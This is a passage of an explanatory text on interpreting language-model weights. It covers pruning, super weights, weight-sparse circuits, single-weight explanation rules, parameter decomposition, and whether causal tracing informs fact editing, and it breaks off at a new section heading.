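The effect of deleting weights depends on which ones are deleted. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) compared three pruning methods by their effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 is about as bad as guessing among six equally likely options. Deleting the smallest weights gave the worst results, often by a wide margin. The other two methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, kept perplexity close to the original for most models, though Wanda raised Falcon 7B's from 19.93 to 85.68.

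Wanda ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of the activation it acts on. The three-weight network shows why this might work better than ranking by size alone. Rescaling changes the output weight from 3 to 1.5, but it also changes the activation that weight acts on from 3 to 6, so the weight's score is 9 in both versions.

Successful pruning does not prove that the deleted weights had no effect. In the example with two interchangeable units, an engineer could delete either one without changing the output, but deleting the other as well would take the output from 1 to 0. The second unit becomes essential once the first is gone, even though the second unit itself has not changed.

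Pruning virtual weights does not make the rest easy to read, either. Turner and colleagues deleted the least effective 70%, which lowered the probability the model gave to the correct next piece by only about 1% on average. But about 100 million virtual weights remained, in a model with 2.9 million original weights.

### Super weights

A few weights are extremely important on their own. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting one weight to zero in Llama-7B, a Meta language model with about seven billion weights, left the model unable to write coherent text. They call such a weight a super weight. For comparison, they kept the super weight and deleted 7,000 other very large weights, some of them larger.

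| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |

The intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4% as the next word after "Summer is hot. Winter is". Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues found between one and six super weights in each model they list, and no more than three in most.

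Even with a super weight, an engineer can't trace an output to a single weight. The super weight sits in an early layer, where it multiplies an already large activation and produces an enormous one. That activation then passes through the rest of the model at almost exactly the same size, whatever the text. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight but restored the enormous activation, average accuracy recovered only to about 50%, so the weight must also work in other ways.

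Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced the process in a later model, Llama-2-7B. Each piece of text can draw only on itself and the pieces before it. The first piece has nothing before it, so its activations are not averaged with any others and remain unusually extreme. They switch on unit 7890 in an early layer, a unit that hardly reacts to the other pieces. Most of the unit's outgoing weights are close to zero, but a few are large. One of these, which Yu and colleagues had listed as this model's super weight, sends the activation to position 2533 in the main channel. Later layers then direct a large share of their attention to the first piece, even if it is irrelevant. When Li and colleagues prevented a later piece from drawing on anything before it, that piece attracted the same excess attention.

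The enormous activation seems to serve as a constant that the rest of the model relies on. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites earlier work in which such activations did not form if the designers gave the model adjustable constants for the purpose. The activation's role as a constant would explain why deleting a super weight does so much damage. The model needs that weight to produce almost any sensible word, including "cold", so ablation shows that the weight is necessary but not why the model produced "cold" rather than "snowy".

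Later work suggests that super weights are not universal, though the evidence is incomplete. Subramanian and colleagues deleted the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in five models, and all five broke down. In OLMo-1B, which has 1.3 billion weights, deleting two raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. Deleting the two largest weights in the relevant layers of five other models had no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues find them by looking for enormous activations, not large weights. In layers like Llama's, an engineer could halve a super weight and its unit's other outgoing weights, then double one set of the unit's incoming weights, without changing any output.

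Models built from many experts, like Kimi K3, may be less vulnerable. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) tested several and found that only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when he deleted its candidate super weights. Those three weights were in the same three experts, out of 6,144, that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already found to be critical. Wesel suggests that most such models spread their work too evenly for one weight to become indispensable, but he did not test this explanation.

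Even an indispensable weight depends on the weights around it. Subramanian and colleagues tried to teach OLMo-1B to answer science questions by training only its 4,096 largest weights and freezing the rest. Accuracy fell from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy to 64%, although they ran this comparison only once.

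Other weights can also take over a super weight's function. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting one from OLMo-1B and then training a small patch to a single row of weights. The patch restored about 93% of the lost performance. It spread the deleted weight's function over other weights in the row instead of recreating that weight.

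## How many single weights can researchers explain?

A single weight in an ordinary language model rarely has a clear meaning, partly because of superposition. Some researchers have therefore trained models with so few connections that people have a better chance of understanding each connection. OpenAI published models of this kind in November 2025, and in July 2026 two other researchers tested individual weights in one of them. They could explain about one in seven of its nonzero weights by their strictest count, and almost none of the weights in ordinary models.

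### Training a model with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, on Python code. At the start of training, every weight can take any value. After each adjustment, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each table and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer and fewer over the first half of training, until the sparsest models have about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. The models can adapt to these removals because they are still learning, whereas deleting the smallest weights from a finished model can do a lot of damage.

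OpenAI says the aim is a network in which each neuron has a few dozen connections instead of thousands. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons, because each extra neuron uses some of them up.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks that each require the model to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, it has to write "in" if the line began a "for" loop and a colon if it began a "while" loop. To find the part of the model responsible for a task, they attached an on/off switch to every node. A node is a neuron, a channel of the attention mechanism, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the main channel. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation.

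A second round of training kept the weights fixed and adjusted only the switches, to find the fewest nodes that could keep the error on the task down to 0.15. A model has that error if it always gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. The nodes that stay on and the nonzero weights between them are the circuit for that task.

Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many weights as circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers froze the circuit and left everything else on, the model did badly at the task. In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights led to both smaller circuits and better predictions.

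### Nine weights that close a quotation

A string of text in Python has to close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The sparse model's circuit for matching the marks has 12 nodes and 9 weights. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and another tells the two kinds apart.

| Opening mark | Detector | Classifier | Value copied to the end | Closing mark |
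|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | Positive | Positive | Positive | Double |
| Single | Positive | Negative | Negative | Single |

When the string is about to end, the attention mechanism in a later layer uses the detector to find the opening mark, ignoring the text in between. It copies the classifier's value to the current position. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value a single mark.

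Within this task, a person can say what each of the nine weights is for, as with the lender's 2 and −3. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of which play no part in the task. Only some of the circuit's nodes kept exactly the same meaning across all of the model's training text.

Understanding a second circuit helps researchers predict when it will make mistakes. The circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or, if the list sits inside another list, with two. One channel responds to opening brackets, the model averages that response over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a nested list. Suppose the response is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. One bracket in 10 pieces of text gives an average of 0.1, and two give 0.2. But two brackets in 40 pieces give only 0.05, so the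 circuit should treat a long nested list as a flat one.

Gao and colleagues tested this prediction and confirmed that the full model failed on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability, whose internals nobody had analyzed, also failed. Someone who had seen only the model's outputs would have had little reason to test long lists.

Each of these explanations took a researcher roughly a day. The researchers explained three circuits, which they had picked for looking simple. Even so, the nodes of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, not counting some that the researchers left out of their description. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

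The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because AI chips multiply solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. The researchers struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of the number in Kimi K3. Barez and colleagues still listed both problems in November 2026.

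Gao and colleagues hope to build an interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to look for the same circuits in larger models. They do not expect sparse models to match the leading dense ones. In a first attempt to connect sparse and dense models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translator between their activations at every layer. They changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

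Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid sparse training. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, they approximate each weight table of a finished dense model by the product of two tables that are mostly zeros. The resulting circuits are small, but they are made of new weights rather than the model's own.

### When does one weight matter?

The nine weights in the quotation circuit have clear roles when the model is closing a string, but they may do other work elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested single weights on general text instead of one task. For each weight they sampled, they went through four steps:

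1. They ablated the weight and measured how much the model's prediction changed at each position in a body of text.
2. They collected the positions with the largest changes, enough to account for 90% of the total change.
3. They gave these to a language model, which wrote 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short program that answers yes or no for any position, based on the piece of text there and up to eight pieces on either side.
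4. They scored every rule, kept the best one and tested it on new text.

The scoring uses two numbers. Suppose that removing a weight everywhere raises the model's average error by 0.0010. The researchers first put the weight back only where the rule answers yes. If the error is now just 0.0002 above normal, then

recovery = 1 − 0.0002 / 0.0010 = 80%

They then put the weight back only where the rule answers no. If the error is 0.0009 above normal, then

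inverse = 1 − 0.0009 / 0.0010 = 10%

A good rule has high recovery and low inverse, since the weight should matter only where the rule applies. To pass, a rule needs a recovery of at least 75% and an inverse of at most 25%. It also has to apply no more than half the time, because a rule that nearly always applied would recover almost everything without explaining anything. A rule that applied at random half the time would get about 50% on both measures and fail.

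One weight in OpenAI's sparse model has an almost perfect rule. The rule is true when the current word is "import" or "from", which Python programmers use to load other people's code. Removing the weight raises the average error by 0.00042. Recovery is 100% and inverse is 0%.

Recovery can also exceed 100%. In another sparse model, recovery was 122% for a weight that matters at the word "as", and the inverse was −22%. The model predicted text slightly better when this weight worked only at "as" than when it worked everywhere, so the weight must make predictions slightly worse elsewhere. Turner and colleagues found the same mix of helpful and harmful effects in their virtual weights.

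### How many weights pass

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared four models. One was OpenAI's sparse code model. Two came from *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, in which Drori (2026) repeated OpenAI's method and trained small sparse and dense models on simple English stories. The fourth was Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model with about 70 million weights.

| Model | Type | Nonzero weights with a robust rule |
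|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | Sparse | 15% |
| Drori's story model | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori's comparison model | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Dense | 0.4% |

The researchers scored each weight's rule again on ten separate samples of new text. They counted the weight as robust only if the rule passed and reliably scored higher than a meaningless rule would.

Less strict counts give higher figures. In the paper's abstract, the share of explainable weights in sparse models is 12% to 31%. The 9.6% found under the robust standard is below that range, so the abstract's figures must rest on a different standard. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17% to 35% for the sparse models and 5% to 9% for the dense ones in its abstract. Those are the rates after a single check on new text. Applying the robust standard instead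 removes about half of the explained weights in the sparse models and more than four-fifths of those in the dense models.

The dense models lose so much because many of their rules had passed by luck. If someone writes 100 rules and keeps the one that fits a text best, that rule will often suit that particular text, and its score on other text will fall towards that of a random rule. In the sparse models, 85% to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted when the researchers changed the text, so a high score mostly reflected the weight. In Pythia-70m, only 47% persisted.

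The ranking of the four models is more trustworthy than the percentages. The share of weights that passed varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, with stronger rule-writing models explaining more, but the ranking stayed the same. It also stayed the same when the researchers raised or lowered the pass mark.

The comparison partly reflects the size of each weight's effect. Weights with large effects are easier to explain than weights with tiny ones, and the sparse models have a larger share of them. A dense model spreads its work over more weights, so each has a smaller effect for a rule to detect. But effect size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the rules for the few influential weights in the dense models also held up worse on new text.

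All these rates leave out the weights that are exactly zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a zero weight needs no explanation, so people can account for the great majority of all the weights in a sparse model. But only the nonzero weights contribute to the model's output, and at least 85% of them have no rule at the robust standard.

### What a rule leaves out

A rule describes when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight does. An engineer who knows the rule for "import" and "from" still can't tell whether the weight makes the name of a code library more likely as the next word or makes something else less likely. To find out, the engineer would need to follow the connections, as Gao and colleagues did for the quotation marks.

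The rules can also miss weights that have a clear purpose. One weight in OpenAI's model makes a closing quotation mark less likely while a string is still open. When rules could use only the current piece of text, the best rule for this weight scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When rules could use text up to eight pieces back, the best one scored 0.83, above the 0.75 needed to pass. Even then, a short program can't easily check whether a phrase refers to a person, or whether an earlier sentence was a question. Some of the unexplained weights may depend on conditions like these.

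Where the rules work, they can show more about a neuron than its activations do. One neuron in Drori's sparse story model responds strongly to verbs of speech, such as "announced" and "whispered", so a researcher who looked only at its activations would call it a speech-verb detector. It has 86 nonzero incoming weights. Removing any one of 66 of them had an effect too small to measure. Of the other 20, six raise the activation at speech verbs, three lower it at words like "thought" and "believed", one responds to "would" and "could", seven respond to commas and full stops, and three respond to narrower patterns. The neuron therefore separates speech from thought, which isn't clear from the label "speech-verb detector". Not all 20 rules pass, and the one for "would" and "could" had a recovery of only 27%.

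The 66 weights with no measurable effect may still be useful, since removing one weight at a time can't reveal weights that can replace each other. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also drew their new text from the same kind of source as the original text, so they do not know whether a rule for a weight in the story model would hold for other kinds of text, such as legal documents.

### Different methods find different circuits

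The single-weight test changes one weight and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Pruning isolates a circuit by switching off nearly everything else, and Drori found that this can produce circuits that the intact model does not use.

Drori first confirmed OpenAI's main result, that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than a dense model, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on a third. Drori then invented a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods," the correct next word was "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A comparable circuit for a real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. With so many nodes to choose from, pruning can assemble a circuit that does a task even if the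 model never did it.

Pruning can also find the wrong method for a task the model can perform. In a sentence like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned the model using only sentences that paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The intact model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it cannot have relied on choosing the opposite gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs produced an accurate enough circuit. Many of these circuits did choose the opposite gender to the second name, and gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender.

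Drori set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori now suspects that using averages would have given more faithful, though larger, circuits. This criticism applies to the pruning rather than to sparse training, and it matters most for circuits that nobody has checked by other means. Gao and colleagues did check the bracket circuit by testing the full model on long nested lists, where it made the mistakes that the circuit had predicted.

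A task may also have no single right circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that a language model can have several circuits for one task that share few connections and each preserve nearly all of the model's performance. The small network with two interchangeable units is a simple example. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites research in which different sentence templates for the same task also led to systematically different circuits.

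Researchers who agree on the circuits can still reach opposite conclusions about whether two models share one. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with about 416 million weights to write short logical proofs. They compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each circuit, they listed the ten most heavily used attention heads, which are blocks that each carry out part of the attention mechanism. They calculated the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of heads on both by the number on at least one. Two lists that share eight heads contain 12 different heads, so their overlap is 8 / 12 = 0.67.

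The average overlap of 0.666 is weak evidence that the two models work in much the same way, because it depended heavily on how the program broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the program chose among them in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu kept the same circuits and scores but broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head for every two pairs of lists. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, close to the roughly 0.155 expected by chance.

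A low overlap doesn't prove that the models solve proofs differently, either, because differently numbered heads can do the same job in separately trained models, just as differently numbered units can.

Other findings from the same circuits were more solid. Some proofs combined two logical rules, and their circuits contained parts that did not appear in the circuits for either rule alone. When Sheng and Fu disabled these extra parts in the sparse model, accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. Sheng and Fu recommend that anyone who reports a circuit also state how they extracted it, how they broke ties, and how much overlap they would expect by chance.

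## Can weights be regrouped into parts that have a meaning?

Sparse training makes some single weights readable, but only in models trained for that purpose. Another approach, called parameter decomposition, starts with an ordinary trained model and looks for groupings of its weights that are easier to understand than the weights themselves. It has produced readable parts in small language models, and engineers have used a few of these parts to change what a model does.

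### A matrix that splits in two

The weights between two layers form a table, or matrix, with a column for each input and a row for each output. Suppose that a tiny layer has this matrix:

```
 3    1
 4   −2
```

Suppose also that earlier layers represent a female noun by the activations (1, 1) and a plural noun by (1, −1). For a female noun, the outputs are 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4 and 4 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 2, or (4, 2). For a plural noun, they are (2, 6). Each of the four weights affects the outputs for both gender and number. If an engineer sets the 3 to zero to change one of them, the other changes too: the outputs become (1, 2) for a female noun and (−1, 6) for a plural noun.

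The same matrix is also the sum of two simpler ones:

```
 3    1       2   2       1   −1
          =           +
 4   −2       1   1       3   −3
```

Each of the simpler matrices is built from two short lists of numbers, u and v, and each entry is a number from u times a number from v. The matrix that begins with 2 has u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 1). The list v sets what this component reads from the input. Applying v gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 for a female noun and 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 for a plural noun. The list u sets what the component writes to the output, which for a female noun is 2 × (2, 1) = (4, 2). This component therefore deals only with gender. The other component, with u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −1), deals only with grammatical number, so an engineer can delete it without changing the output for a female noun.

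For a real matrix W, the aim is again to find components that add up to approximately the whole matrix, W ≈ Σ uvᵀ. Here Σ means "add up all the components" and ᵀ means that v lies along a row. There can be more components than rows or columns. For example, if three internal features share two units through superposition, a 2 × 2 matrix may need three components.

Every matrix can be split in infinitely many ways. Our example can also be split into its two columns, one containing 3 and 4 and the other 1 and −2. This is equally correct arithmetic, but both columns contribute to every female noun and every plural noun. Researchers therefore need rules for choosing a split.

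### Four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements.

| Requirement | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The components add up to the original weights | They could form a different program that happens to give the same answers |
| Each input needs only a few components | The split into columns would be as good as the split into gender and number |
| Removing the other components, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged | The components could amount to a list of memorised answers |
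| Each component is as simple as possible | The whole model could count as one component |

The third requirement is the hardest to meet. Wherever the model does not need a component, the answer must stay the same whether that component is on, off or halfway between. A decomposition could have one component for every text in the training data, each built to give the model's answer to that text alone, plus one more that makes all the components add up to the model's weights. Each text would then need only one component to reproduce the model's answer perfectly, but the components would reveal nothing about how the model works. This decomposition fails the third requirement because switching on some of the other components as well would interfere and change the answer.

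This also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of components explains the model's answer to one sentence and another set explains its answer to a second, the model should still give both answers when it has both sets.

### From toy networks to a language model

The methods have developed quickly. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes the early versions. Attribution-based decomposition, from early 2025, used components that each spanned the whole model. It scored them by attribution and kept the few with the highest scores. This required a lot of memory, because each component took up as much as the model itself.

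Stochastic decomposition, published later that year, used the small uvᵀ components instead and trained a helper network to estimate, from 0 to 1, how necessary each component is for a given input. If the estimate is 0.3, the procedure multiplies the component by a random number between 0.3 and 1 and checks whether the model's output stays the same. An unnecessary component can get any multiplier from 0 to 1.

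Random tests can miss the few combinations of multipliers that do serious damage. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues, several of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an adversarial version that searches for the most damaging multipliers and trains the components to withstand them. It also penalises components that many inputs need, which favours putting unrelated functions in separate components.

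They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the tables that convert text to numbers and back. The procedure had room for 38,912 components but used about 10,000. On average, the model needed 205 of them, or about 2%, at each position in a text. Many had a recognisable role. For instance, one responded to the word "it", and another to "and", "or" and "but".

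The decomposition meets the requirements only approximately. When the researchers kept only the components that the helper network marked as at all necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Removing supposedly unnecessary components also did more damage when the researchers searched longer for a harmful combination. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is 0 when the predictions are identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition, but not one that withstands every adversarial search, since such a search can also exploit random interference that hardly ever matters in normal use.

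### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their decomposition method with transcoders, which are separate networks that use internal features to imitate a model's layers. At first, the decomposition lost less accuracy for the same number of active parts. But transcoders are normally trained to copy each layer's output, while the decomposition is trained to preserve the model's final output. When the researchers trained the transcoders to preserve the final output too, the decomposition no longer had an advantage.

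The decomposition's remaining advantage was reliability. It added between 0.32 and 0.42 to the model's prediction error in every test. Some transcoders trained on the original model's activations added as little as 0.18 when tested on the same kind of activations, but 2.9 to 3.5 when each had to work with activations that earlier transcoders had altered. The decomposition is made from the model's own weights, so it has less freedom to learn a substitute calculation that works only under its training conditions.

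The decomposition also used between 6,500 and 7,000 components even when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the usual amount. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the internal features available to them, often by splitting one broad feature into several narrow ones.

But repeated runs did not find the same components. The researchers matched each component's u and v with the most similar ones from another run and scored their similarity on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The average similarity was 0.48 for u and 0.52 for v, well above the 0.13 for untrained components but below the 0.61 to 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a component's label describes a part found by one useful way of dividing up the weights, and another analysis might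 not find that part.

### Why the model writes "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of components that would preserve this prediction even when an adversary interfered with the rest. The set they found had 150 components, and two routes through it contributed most to the prediction.

One route carries information about gender. Components in the first layer respond to "princess", and the attention mechanism in the last layer copies the result to the position of "lost". When the researchers removed one component at the end of this route, the model's top prediction changed to "his". The other route starts from the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The components do not always have a single clear meaning. One on the gender route responds to women's names but also to scientific text.

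The researchers then repeated the search without an adversary, switching off everything outside the set. This time they needed only six components, which lay almost exactly on the same two routes and gave "her" a probability of 89.5%. But when an adversary could switch some of the other components back on, the probability fell below 0.05%. The six components can produce "her" on their own, but they can't counteract the parts of the model that make other words more likely. Drori found a similar problem in sparse models, where pruning produced neat circuits that the intact model did not use.

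For "The prince lost", the larger search found 160 components, 95 of which were also in the "princess" set at the same positions. The small search again found six. When the researchers ran the "princess" sentence with only those six, the model wrote "his", which suggests that it writes the male pronoun unless something in the sentence points to another one.

Even the set of 150 components is not a full explanation. When tested against an adversary, it gave "her" a probability of only 44.3%, and the researchers did not try to explain every component in it. The connection strengths are also computed from gradients, so they measure how much one component affected another on this sentence, not the rule that relates them.

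### Cheaper decompositions and larger models

Decomposing even this small model took a lot of computation. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the computation by decomposing only what a model uses for a chosen kind of text. The procedure also runs on ordinary text, where a catch-all matrix handles everything the model doesn't need for the chosen text. On the chosen text, an adversary can remove this matrix, so the components must be sufficient without it.

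They tried this on the same four-layer model with CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 components. A model made of these alone predicted CSS much as the original did, but failed on other programming languages and on English, where it tended to repeat "the". Many of the components also matter outside CSS, so deleting them all to remove the model's knowledge of CSS would also affect its predictions on other text.

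A weight matrix can be split into components in many ways. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) addresses this problem by tying each component to an internal feature. An encoder detects which features are present at each position, and each feature switches its own component on or off. The components learn to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to, so the training signal does not have to travel back from the end of the model.

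Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four passages that activated a component and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Model | Approximate size | Tied to internal features | Adversarial decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million weights | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion weights | 62% | 20% |
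| Qwen-3-8B | 8 billion weights | 57% | 22% |

The adversarial method thus did no better than chance, or barely better, on the larger models. Cao and colleagues also removed selected components from the weights and compared the effect on the internal features they were targeting with the effect on all others. On Qwen-3-8B, these edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random components when they aimed at one feature, and 11.1 times when they aimed at several. The figures for the adversarial method were 0.9 and 0.8. Even the better edits were imprecise; with one target, they changed the intended feature only about 5% as much as they changed the others.

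These gains come with a weaker guarantee that the components reflect the original model's calculation. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that components add up to the original weights and that unneeded components can be removed in any combination, because enforcing them had mixed or harmful effects on the scores. A component can therefore have a clear label and still be part of a calculation that substitutes for the model's own. The odd-one-out test can't detect this because it measures only whether the passages that activate a component have something in common.

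In a separate analysis, they decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small. In one layer, a component that responds to names such as NBC, ABC and Fox passes its result to another that responds to news in general. They also removed a pair of components that their analysis linked to a known pattern of attention to repeated names, and the pattern largely disappeared. Results like this are better evidence that the model itself uses a component, because they come from changing the model.

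### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Engineers would like to use such findings to correct a model, for example by replacing an outdated fact without retraining. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that locating where a model stores a fact did not help in choosing which weights to edit, although the weights that store the fact seem the obvious ones to change.

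They located facts with a method called causal tracing. An intact model might give "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% after "The Space Needle is in the city of". The researchers add noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.1%. They then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and see how much of the probability returns. If it rises to 46.2%, the tracing effect for those layers is

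(46.2 − 0.1) / (92.3 − 0.1) = 0.5

A high value suggests that these layers carry the fact. To change facts, Hase and colleagues mainly used ROME, an editing method that adds a single uvᵀ matrix to the weights of one layer. They worked with GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, and replaced each of 652 facts it predicted correctly with a false one. If tracing finds the right place to edit, edits to a layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there.

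ROME's edits did not work better where tracing had found a stronger effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so it could overwrite a fact in many places where tracing had not found it.

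The network with three weights shows how this can happen. It computes 3 × max(0, 2a − b), which is 9 for the input (2, 1). An engineer who wants 18 instead can change the 3 to 6 or the 2 to 3.5. Both edits work, but neither shows where the 9 came from. In a deep model, an edit in one layer can likewise override what the other layers contribute.

Hase and colleagues found a link between tracing results and editing success when they changed the editing task to resemble tracing, by adding noise to the subject and using the edit to restore the true answer. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

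### What researchers have found since

Later work mostly supports this result, at least for whole layers. The layer a fact is traced to can depend on its wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which were traced to layers 16, 12 and 20. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that fill in missing words instead of always writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit (a correlation of 0.98), but in the other, Dream, the match was weak (0.33). Both figures compare layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared facts within a layer, so even the close match in LLaDA does not mean that tracing a particular fact would show where to edit it.

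A successful edit is also poor evidence about location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* gives an example in which edits seem to give strong evidence for a location that is clearly wrong.

Finding the right kind of part may matter more than finding the right layer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the parts of a model that look up a fact, such as an athlete's sport, from the parts that later extract it to produce an answer. Methods that rank parts by their effect on the output tend to choose the extracting parts. According to the paper, edits based on these methods are less robust because they change the lookup less. *SCAN* (2026) describes an editing method that selects parts smaller than layers. After 1,000 edits in a row, the method beat its competitors on almost every measure. The comparison tested complete methods, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit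 came from better locations.

Parameter decomposition offers a more direct test, because an engineer can edit each component. Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, which said that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. Removing one component from the first layer made "golf" much less likely, and removing two did the same for "basketball". The edit worked in only one direction, since the model still produced "Tiger Woods" when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf.

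Decomposing a model using only two sentences reveals little about what its components do on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey first decomposed a 12-layer model using two lines of Python code it had memorised, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", where "np" and "pd" are the usual short names for two code libraries. The components reproduced both endings, but removing any of them badly disrupted the model on other text. When they added ordinary text and a catch-all matrix, the procedure found components specific to each line. Removing these stopped the model from predicting "np" or "pd" and left its other predictions almost unchanged.

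The researchers then made a harder edit, which the procedure had not trained the components to allow. Within each of two pairs of components, they swapped what the components wrote, kept what each one read, and adjusted the strength. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", but still used both abbreviations normally in unrelated contexts. They tried only these two pairs, so the result is unlikely to be a lucky success picked from many failures.

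Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a component by hand. The component responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and they changed its output so that the model would predict "o", making a surprised face. For comparison, they trained adapters (small sets of additional weights) to do the same job. Adapters trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit. Adapters trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in other text. The researchers say they chose the task because it looked easy, and they see hand edits as most promising where examples are scarce or where people need to understand the change.

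Memorised abbreviations and emoticons are much easier targets than most facts, because a model can express a fact in many ways and may store it more than once. A decomposition method that looks for the fewest necessary components may omit duplicates, so an engineer who deletes the components it finds could leave the fact in place. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model with two copies of the same mechanism, and their method missed many of the duplicate components. A rough check found no sign of missed duplicates for "np" and "pd", but some evidence of them for CSS.

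## Can an output be traced to inputs or internal features instead?

Weights are hard to interpret partly because they have no labels. Inputs are labeled, and people can often tell what an internal feature represents from the texts that activate it. Many methods therefore divide the credit for an output among inputs or internal features rather than weights. Credit for inputs is easy to calculate but can easily be misread. Methods based on internal features have uncovered intermediate steps in a large language model's computation, though only for some prompts.

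### Sharing credit between two conditions

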